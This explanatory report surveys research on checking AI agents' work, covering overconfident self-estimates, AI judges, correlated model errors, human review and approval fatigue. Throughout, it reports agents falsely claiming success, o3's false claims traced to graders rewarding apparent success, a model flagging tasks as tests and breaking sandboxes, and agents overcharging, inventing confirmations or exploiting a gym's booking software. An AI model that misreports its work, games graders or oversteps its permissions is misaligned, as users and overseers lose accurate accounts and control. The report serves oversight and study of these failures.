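Such results can be hard for outsiders to judge. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune (2026) that the Astra card gives "barely any details" about an internal test for made-up facts, not even the number of test items. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model, released in November, wrote that a task might be a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder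 to predict.

Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by o3, an earlier model, to automatic graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

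Developers also publish guidelines on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to state their assumptions when a request is unclear, to limit side effects and to tell the user about them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. For the Lisbon weekend, an agent that followed these guidelines might report that it had booked one double bed because it assumed the travelers were a couple, that one hotel site wouldn't load, and that it had moved a dentist's appointment. The guidelines tell users what a good report should contain, but a report that mentions no assumptions, side effects or mistakes may have left them out.

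### Asking how sure the agent is

A model's percentage estimate of how likely its own work is to be correct can be much too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks each. A second agent running on the same model then looked at the finished work and estimated how likely it was to be correct. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22 percent of the tasks but predicted 77 percent, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35 percent but predicted 73 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 27 percent but predicted 61 percent.

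The estimates were too high, and they also did little to separate good work from bad, so a user could not correct them just by subtracting a fixed amount. When a success was compared with a failure, the success had the higher estimate only 51 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The estimates came closest to the true success rates when Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for bugs first. With an ordinary review, 72 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were 70 percent or higher, compared with 45 percent when the agent looked for bugs. In one task that failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The bug hunter noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new information, and gave the change a 25 percent chance.

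Even so, the agents remained overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug hunt lowered the estimates about equally for successes and failures, so it didn't make the model better at telling the two apart. The other two models seemed to get better at this, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The list of faults is more useful to the user than the new percentage, because someone can check a specific claim such as "this part drops the information".

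Training can make stated confidence more useful. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model by comparing the confidence it stated at each step with how the task turned out. In a simulated online shop, the model gave a step from a successful attempt higher confidence than one from a failed attempt 46 percent of the time before training and 85 percent of the time afterward. Part of the improvement may come from simpler clues, such as how far the agent has got in the task. Users usually can't tell whether a commercial agent has been trained this way to state its confidence.

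### A correct result reached the wrong way

Even when the outcome is right, the agent's report can be wrong, or the agent may have done something the user would never have allowed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a correct outcome reached through violations a "corrupt success". They used simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop, where the usual score depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. They then rechecked the successes to see whether the agent had followed the company's rules and described them correctly, reported prices and times accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

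Depending on the model and the setting, 27 to 78 percent of the successes failed at least one of these tests. The range overstates the danger to customers, because a minor misstatement of company policy counts as much as a wrong charge. An AI judge decided which successes failed, but Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline cases by hand and agreed with about 95 percent of its verdicts.

Some of the violations would have mattered a lot to a traveler. In one case, the agent booked the right flights but told the customer that one of them left at 5:00 p.m., when the airline's data said 11:00 p.m. The customer had also asked for the refund as a travel certificate, and when that failed, the agent put the money on a gift card without asking. In another case, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. The airline's booking page would have shown the right departure time, and a bank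 statement would have shown the charge. Someone who confirmed only that a booking existed could have missed both the wrong time and the overcharge.

The Australian gym case from August 2026, in which an agent took someone else off a waiting list, is harder to catch this way. The Indian Express reports that the agent also exploited weaknesses in the gym's software and made reservations weeks before bookings opened. To find out how he got his place, the user would have needed an honest account from the agent, a careful look at the trace or a complaint from the gym.

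### Questions that give the user something to check

A follow-up question is useful when the answer points to something outside the conversation, such as a booking page, a sent message or a line on a bank statement.

| Question to the agent | What the user can do with the answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Nothing, because it is another statement from the same agent | Everything |
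| "What is the confirmation number, and whose name is it under?" | Look up the booking with the hotel | Whether the hotel was a good choice |
| "Which hotels did you compare, and at what total price? Include links." | Open two or three and compare the prices | Hotels missing from the list |
| "Copy the cancellation terms word for word and link to the page." | Find the passage on the page | Other terms that limit it |
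| "What didn't work, and what did you use instead?" | Visit the page that failed | Failures the agent leaves out |
| "What did you decide that I hadn't specified?" | Correct a bad assumption | Assumptions the agent leaves out |
| "What did you send, change, cancel or pay for?" | Compare the answer with the sent-mail folder, calendar and bank statement | Changes to other people's records |
| "What is most likely to be wrong?" | Check that point first | Faults the agent missed |

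A confirmation number from an agent is not proof of a booking until the user checks it. Cao and colleagues found that one of the models they tested, Mistral Large 3, invented confirmation numbers, prices and flight details. A confirmation number is still useful because the user can ask the hotel whether it is real.

For a large collection, it is better to ask the agent for one line per item, with a detail that appears only in that item. A general question about coverage is not enough, since the OverclaimBench agents misled users even though their instructions asked how they had scoped the review. For 60 receipts, each line could give the shop, date and amount. If the list has 52 lines, eight receipts are missing. If it has 60, the user can compare a few randomly chosen receipts with the list.

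## Using programs and other AI models as checkers

A user can hand some checks to programs or other AI models. A fixed program can count the lines in a list of receipts or test other conditions that someone has written down. An AI judge, which is a language model asked to decide whether another model's work is correct, can read the result or the trace. A second agent can repeat the task so the user can compare the answers. All three methods take little of the user's time, but they differ widely in how many errors they catch.

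### Programs that test written conditions

A fixed program checks data from the finished work or the system of record against a list of conditions and returns a pass or a fail for each one. For the Lisbon hotel, the conditions might be that the reservation covers Saturday night, names both travelers and allows free cancellation. A user can do the same check manually by comparing the hotel's booking page with the list.

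*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used AI to write programs that check an agent's work in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office software and communication tools. The programs read saved files and the applications' internal data instead of the screen. On 120 finished tasks, they agreed with human reviewers 113 times, while an AI judge that read the trace and looked at screenshots agreed 95 times. Some mistakes are almost invisible in a screenshot. For example, two words typed into one spreadsheet cell can look just like two words in neighboring cells.

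Checking exact conditions also separates finished tasks from nearly finished ones. The best agent in this test, GPT-5.4, met 88.4 percent of the conditions on average but met all of them in only 68.3 percent of tasks.

Wei and colleagues tested the checking programs on 450 simple tasks and traced 76 disagreements with an AI evaluator to errors in the programs. The programs agreed with the human reviewers 85 percent of the time before repairs and 94 percent afterward.

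A common fault in checking programs is rejecting good work that doesn't look as the programmer expected. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five public tests had recorded as failures and found that 23 of these verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases the program had rejected an acceptable result. The other seven involved impossible tasks, such as reading the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data. They found no wrong verdicts among the 24 runs from a test that compares records and fields in a business system.

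Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit can't show how often a program passes bad work. For a user, passing bad work is the more serious error, and it happens whenever a requirement is missing from the list. If nobody wrote down the number of beds, the program passes a room with one double bed for two colleagues. It also won't detect that the agent moved a dentist's appointment.

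Some requirements are hard to write as conditions a program can check. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks for this reason. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. A requirement like "a relaxed weekend" would be even harder to write as a condition.

### AI judges and confident wording

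An AI judge is far more flexible than a fixed program because it can work without a list of exact conditions. It takes the result or the trace, usually with the original request, and returns a verdict, often with a confidence score. However, the wording that misleads a user can also mislead the judge.

Advani tested this in a study published in June 2026. The larger of its two data sets contains 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. A program compared the final state of each run with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its closing message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" and no admission such as "I cannot". A manual review of 200 of these labels confirmed 91.5 percent of them.

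| Type of task | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | about 11% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could observe the state of the system independently, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent could. That may be why false success was rare in telecom, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one setting worked this way and it produced just 15 cases. A traveler who can open the hotel's booking page can similarly check the booking without relying on the agent.

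The second data set is closer to personal tasks, with agents handling email, calendars, payments, music and shopping. These agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they stopped. In the 1,879 failed runs where they left a record, they recorded "success" 75.8 percent of the time. Of all their success reports, including those for runs that did succeed, about 71 percent were false. The models include GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figures don't describe today's agents.

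Advani then asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge a sample of the customer-service runs. Advani reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the agent's closing message. No judge beat that score when given a checklist, told to go through the conversation turn by turn, or shown the full task specification with the expected actions.

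The judges took confident wording as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how likely a run was to be complete, three of them scored failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

All 200 personal-app runs in the comparison had failed, and the judges had to separate runs where the agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. The best judge scored only 0.54, but a judge that correctly identified every failure would have given all the runs the same low rating and scored 0.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether judges can detect failure.

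A much simpler program, which Advani trained on the words in labeled examples, did better on the customer-service runs, reaching 0.83. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half of the program's alarms were false. It needs labeled examples from the same kind of task, so it is more useful to a company running thousands of agents than to someone planning a trip.

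### What better judges look at

AI judges can do considerably better when they have the right evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks developed mostly by people at Microsoft. The paper compares it with two earlier judges on 246 human-labeled runs. The ranges in the table cover two sets of runs.

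| Judge | Screenshots it received | Other evidence | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | All, up to a limit | Agent's final answer | 45–60% | 12–24% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | The most relevant | Record of actions | 22–40% | 12–33% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | The most relevant for each requirement | Record of actions, final answer, written requirements | 1–8% | 31–32% |

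The Universal Verifier first writes a list of requirements from the user's request alone. Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote the list and scored the run in one step, it tailored the requirements to what the agent had done. The verifier then picks out the screenshots relevant to each requirement and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. It also searches the run for unrequested actions, such as adding an extra item to the shopping cart.

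Part of the improvement comes from the newer model. When Rosset and colleagues ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2, the judges accepted fewer failures (7 to 28 percent) but rejected more good work. The researchers attribute the Universal Verifier's remaining advantage to how it selects and uses evidence.

All the runs came from one small agent. Rosset and colleagues developed the judge using the set on which it accepted only 1 percent of failures, so the 8 percent from the other set is a better guide. If that rate held for the hypothetical agent that gets 30 out of 100 tasks wrong, the judge would accept about 48 correct results and two wrong ones. It would reject the other 50, including about 22 correct ones. The accepted results would be fairly safe, but the user would still have to check the rejected half.

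The AI judge's reasons can help people catch failures. When human reviewers saw the reasons, they changed about one in six of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because the judge had pointed out something they had missed.

Other judges raise too many false alarms. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents follow policies, compared an AI judge with human reviewers on 207 cases. The judge reported 159 violations, but the reviewers agreed with only 38 of them, so about three out of four reports were false alarms. The judge missed only four violations.

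### When two models agree

A user can also run the task a second time, or give it to a different model, and compare the answers. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of tasks. Both are wrong on 4 percent of tasks (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, and on 20 percent if they always fail on the same tasks. Between these cases, both are wrong on 4 + 16ρ percent of tasks, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

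The next table applies this to yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always agree.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both wrong | Answers differ | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| 0.21 | 7% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.56 | 13% | 14% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which AI judges picked the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With a correlation of 0.56, a second model's agreement lowers the chance of an error in the example only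 from 20 to 15 percent.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models that are both wrong may disagree and reveal the problem, but they often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even between models from different companies.

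Later studies found the same pattern in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so asking a knowledgeable friend may add more than asking another model.

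Choosing a checker from another company doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a checker from another model family didn't reduce the shared errors either. The second stage helped most where its errors overlapped least with those of the model it replaced.

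A checker that makes different mistakes from the model it checks can still be too inaccurate to help. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the small models shared few errors with the leading ones, but a panel of five small and six leading models was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

These studies tested answers to questions. Agents that browse the web may also make the same mistakes because they read the same pages. Two agents that use a comparison site that omits an airline will both miss its flights. Disagreement about a fact is more informative than agreement. If one agent gives a departure time of 9:10 and the other gives 9:40, at least one is wrong, and the user can check the airline's page.

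### Reading a spreadsheet back

In read-back verification, a separate program opens the file an agent has saved and reads its contents, and a second model compares them with the request. This can reveal errors that the agent couldn't see while it was working. For instance, an agent may write a formula into a spreadsheet without seeing the number the formula produces.

In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) tested the method on 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook, and the office program LibreOffice recalculates it. Other software then reads the values, and a small model trained by Leni, the company that sells the system, compares them with the request. If the small model reports a problem, Claude tries to fix it, with at most two rounds of checking. Dastidar is Leni's founder and chief executive, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

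The system got 91.25 percent of the tasks right, compared with 80.25 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The comparison is unpaired, because Dastidar took the second figure from a public leaderboard where the model used a three-line prompt. Most of the difference came from better instructions and other software around the model. Read-back verification added only 1.5 percentage points, or six workbooks.

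Dastidar also counted what the checker caught in the 397 tasks where it ran:

| | Workbook correct | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker approved it | 357 | 32 |
| Checker reported a problem | 0 | 8 |

The checker flagged eight of the 40 workbooks that had errors and missed the other 32. It raised no false alarms, and Claude repaired six of the eight. An approved workbook would still have an 8 percent chance of containing an error, compared with 10 percent before the check.

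The outcome also depended on which model did the comparing. When Claude checked its own workbooks, successful repairs fell from six to two. Dastidar takes this as a sign that the checker should be independent of the model that did the work. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single internal run that didn't include a general-purpose model from another company. Leni's checker also wasn't fully independent, since the company had trained it with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher.

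### Checking with a second chat window

Someone who can't program can still apply the useful parts of these methods. None of the studies tested the following routine on household tasks, but each step addresses a weakness they found.

- Start a fresh session, with any memory of earlier chats turned off, and leave out the first agent's report. The new session then doesn't begin with a confident claim that the work is done.
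- Provide the original sources: the request as first written, the list of requirements, the hotel's own confirmation and the airline's fare terms. If the second model sees only the agent's summary, it can't discover that the summary is wrong.
- Ask it to find faults and to quote the evidence. A suitable request is "For each requirement, quote the line that shows it is met, or say that there is none. Then list anything else that conflicts with what I asked for."

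For the Lisbon weekend, the second model might quote "1 double bed" from the hotel's confirmation and "cabin bag not included" from the fare terms. The user can find both lines in seconds, and knows whether the travelers are a couple, so can judge whether one bed is a problem. But the model can't detect a cheaper flight that isn't in the documents, or a moved appointment in a calendar it wasn't given.

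A request to find faults also invites false alarms, so the user should look up each reported fault before acting on it.

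## What people catch and miss when they review an agent's work

A person still has to decide whether to use an agent's result, whatever a program or a second model has flagged. Reviewers tend to check the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as a sum. They often overlook a figure the agent estimated or a choice it made without asking, because nothing looks wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Microsoft, ran three studies of how people review an agent's work, with twelve participants each. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of every action and regular screenshots.

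### A pizza, a recipe list and an aquarium pass

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could change the plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results measure what the person and the agent achieved together.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
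| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The family in the aquarium task had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium had separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted default choices like this unless the participant had asked for something else, so none of the ten wrong answers was counted as wrong for this reason alone.

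In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. Opening the cart, the system of record, would have revealed the mistake.

Several participants reviewed only the final answer, or looked further only when something in it seemed implausible. An estimated ticket price usually seems plausible, so people who review this way tend to miss that it's an estimate. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

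### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

The second study tested whether a better summary of the agent's work would help. Participants saw a finished answer to a question and had to decide whether it was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. The full trace was always available, along with one of three summaries:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to the relevant screenshots.
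- A specification listed the requirements, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions it had made.

The table shows how participants did with each summary.

| Summary | Wrong answers spotted | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

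The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages of wrong answers spotted correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each summary also came with its own set of questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. Even with the list, participants missed about a third of the wrong answers.

Participants also spent longer with the list and went back to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some complained that the list lacked context about what the agent had done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this might have made people think harder, but they didn't test the idea.

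### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent had visited the right website and its directory of people, which seemed logical.

A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because the mistake can be in a detail that a summary of the steps leaves out. Suppose an agent opens an aquarium's website, finds the price page and copies a number from the wrong row. The summary "found the ticket prices on the official site" would be true, but it wouldn't show which row the agent used.

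The process is more useful for finding a missing step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a review's writer had a child, as the question required.

Visible evidence misled people in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because it came with screenshots for every point they could think of, though they didn't always look at all the screenshots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on human oversight, reports that people also take fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

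### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into the trace. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it opened the passage or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

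Participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with the new interface and 73 percent with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the ordinary interface. Participants who spotted an error did so faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

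It also changed how sure people felt. The table shows their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the participant did | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Spotted a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |

With the ordinary interface, people who accepted a wrong answer felt less sure than people who accepted a correct one, and that doubt could have led them to keep checking. With the new interface, the difference disappeared. The averages for missed errors are based on only 11 judgments each, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

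The check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers made the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green check mark. One participant accepted results because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Others checked the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots, but missed an error elsewhere.

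No version of the interface could show whether the agent had searched thoroughly. One participant who had just run into this limit said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." The participant could check local claims, such as a single fact, but not a global claim about the whole search.

All the participants worked for one large technology firm and had some familiarity with agents. The questions had definite answers, unlike many personal tasks. The second study used answers from GPT-4o and the third from GPT-5, both now old models. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to see. People may miss more mistakes in daily life, since several participants said they wouldn't normally put so much effort into checking.

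*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem in programming. In its main study, 36 people worked with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect. Those who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Confirming only that a hotel reservation exists is a similarly generic check.

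### Taking part in the work

Users can also get involved earlier, by correcting the agent's plan or approving its steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks. A simulated assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a numbered plan and carried it out one step at a time.

Each of the four groups had about 60 people. The first group left everything to the assistant, the second could edit the plan, the third could approve or correct each action, and the fourth could do both. The table compares the results of the first and fourth groups, except in the last column, which covers all four and shows how often participants' trust in the plan matched the researchers' rating of it.

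| Task | Original plan | Correct result, assistant alone | Correct result, user edits and approves | Trust matched plan quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 13% | 11–27% |
| Paying off a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 75% | 11–21% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 52% | 3–10% |
| Changing weekday alarms | Good | 95% | 82% | 80–97% |
| Booking return flights | Good | 98% | 90% | 82–90% |
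| Planning a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 22% | 75–85% |

Involving users did fix some errors. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one out. A few participants fixed this by splitting the step. In the Japan task, the plan was good, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who approved each step could correct that choice.

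Users also damaged correct work. Those who could edit the plan for the alarms sometimes made it worse. Averaged over all six tasks, 56 percent of results were correct with full user involvement and 54 percent with none, a difference that is not statistically significant.

To measure trust, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with a perfect rating or distrusted any other plan. Trust was calibrated only about half the time in every group, because participants trusted most plans, whether good or flawed (see the last column of the table).

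This measure is somewhat harsh, because trusting the credit card plan wasn't unreasonable. The plan had a flaw, but the assistant working alone still got the right result 78 percent of the time. He and colleagues also asked whether participants trusted the execution to give a correct outcome. Their answers matched the actual results about 65 percent of the time, whether or not they had approved each step.

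Correcting one mistake doesn't show a person how many others remain. Participants could repair the currency plan by noticing one badly written step, but to know whether to trust the result, they also had to judge everything they hadn't corrected, and most of it looked fine. Gaole He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they were neatly structured and covered most of the request. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", and later realized that a couple had needed another look.

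Taking part also required more effort and made people less confident. This loss of confidence was general and didn't help them tell right results from wrong ones. People with more experience of automatic assistants tended to trust the assistant more, and their trust matched the results slightly less often.

Approving a good plan does not replace checking the outcome. Of 717 runs with a perfect plan, 235 ended in a wrong result, and nearly half of those failures involved a wrong detail in an otherwise correct action. For example, an agent with a perfect plan to "book the hotel for Saturday" can still book the wrong Saturday.

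The assistant in this experiment was much weaker than current agents, and participants risked no money of their own. They received a £0.05 bonus for each good plan and each correct result. Someone about to pay off a real credit card would probably check the work more closely.

### Colored quotations and admissions of doubt

An interface can also point to the parts that most need checking. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested this with 26 creative professionals who developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 documents. In one version, a program compared each quotation with its source and underlined the quotation in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the source at the right place.

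The colors drew attention to the right quotations. Participants moved the pointer over each yellow or red quotation an average of about 3.2 times, compared with 0.9 times for each green one. Xu and colleagues later checked all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the assistant had made up. The program was useful because it compared each quotation's wording with the source instead of relying on the assistant's estimate of its own confidence.

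It's less clear that people checked more thoroughly. They pointed at citations six times as often as with the ordinary version, but 95 percent of the time they were pointing at the colored underlines, which the ordinary version didn't have. They opened only slightly more sources, 2.6 per person compared with 1.8, and the difference could be due to chance. Their trust in the assistant rose from 4.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. The researchers didn't measure whether participants kept the wrong quotations out of their stories.

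A green underline means only that the words appear in the source. The source may still be out of date, as one participant complained, or the quotation may not support the assistant's point.

An agent can also express doubt in words. In *Keeping Agents Honest* (2026), Asisof, Sou and Nißen argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to verify an answer. They ran an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who checked an answer by reading the agent's explanations found the process smoother than people who checked the information sources, but reported less trust and reliance.

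A source often lets the user verify an answer more directly than an explanation does, so the smoother check isn't necessarily the better one. Trusting an answer less helps the user only when the answer is wrong.

### Whether people check at all

In most of these experiments, the researchers asked people to judge or improve the work, but nobody asks them to at home. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how they use ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 38 percent said they always verify the information they get, 51 percent said they do so selectively, and 11 percent said they never do.

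People probably check less than they say. Some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted accepting summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

Many participants decided whether to check based on the stakes, which fits the cost formula. Others went by gut feeling and checked only when an answer seemed strange. This can miss mistakes that look ordinary, such as an estimated ticket price or a double bed for two colleagues.

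The survey was about a chatbot, which shows its answer directly to the user, but an agent leaves much more to read. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use an agent for the first time, either OpenAI's Operator or a similar product called Manus. Manus produced its log faster than people could follow. Some participants ignored pages of it and judged only the final result. Others wanted to keep up with the log but couldn't tell whether entries such as "clicking element" meant that something had gone wrong.

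Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical error, and many didn't realize it. When Operator froze without a message, they blamed the website, their security settings or themselves. They were better at noticing things that conflicted with what they knew. One participant questioned a rental car for $10 a day, and another noticed that Manus had listed courses that didn't exist. Participants still rated the usability of both agents as good or excellent for most tasks.

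### Approval fatigue

When an agent asks for permission before acting, the user can prevent a mistake only by reading the request. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Most of the evidence comes from people who use agents for programming or on their own computers.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with 16 people who used agents, only three said they read permission requests carefully. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request was unclear about what would happen. Some reports involved both.

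Turning off the requests can be understandable. According to the same analysis, users may otherwise face hundreds in one session. At ten seconds each, reading 200 requests would take more than half an hour, longer than many personal tasks take by hand.

A long record of approvals doesn't show that a user has learned to trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. Its participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. An agent with permission to edit a calendar could move a dentist's appointment that the user hadn't asked it to change. If the user refuses a request, the agent may still try another way to finish the task, because agents are designed to look for alternatives.

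Fewer and clearer requests should help. "Move the dentist from Saturday at 10:00 to Tuesday at 16:00?" shows the user what will change, unlike "Allow access to calendar?" Users can also set limits in advance. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system built around such limits, and participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the usual requests. One kind of limit let the agent send emails only to addresses at a particular company. Approval screens for payments carry the same risk of fatigue.

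### An order for reviewing the work

These findings suggest that people reviewing an agent's work should first write down the requirements, then read the assumptions, and then open the evidence for the claim that would do the most harm if it were wrong. None of the studies tested the whole routine, but each step addresses a mistake that participants made.

It helps to write down the requirements before reading the result, because the result can change what seems acceptable. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was probably good enough. That may have been sensible, but the request was for all six. With a list written beforehand, users can see when they are lowering the standard.

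Reading the answer first can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers helped people when the model was right but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong, and people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. This pattern didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

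For the aquarium passes, the requirements might be current prices from the official website, the right ages for both children, four visits, and coverage for the whole family. If the agent provides its own list, the user can compare the two lists and add anything missing. A check mark on the agent's list shouldn't count as evidence until the user has opened the source behind it.

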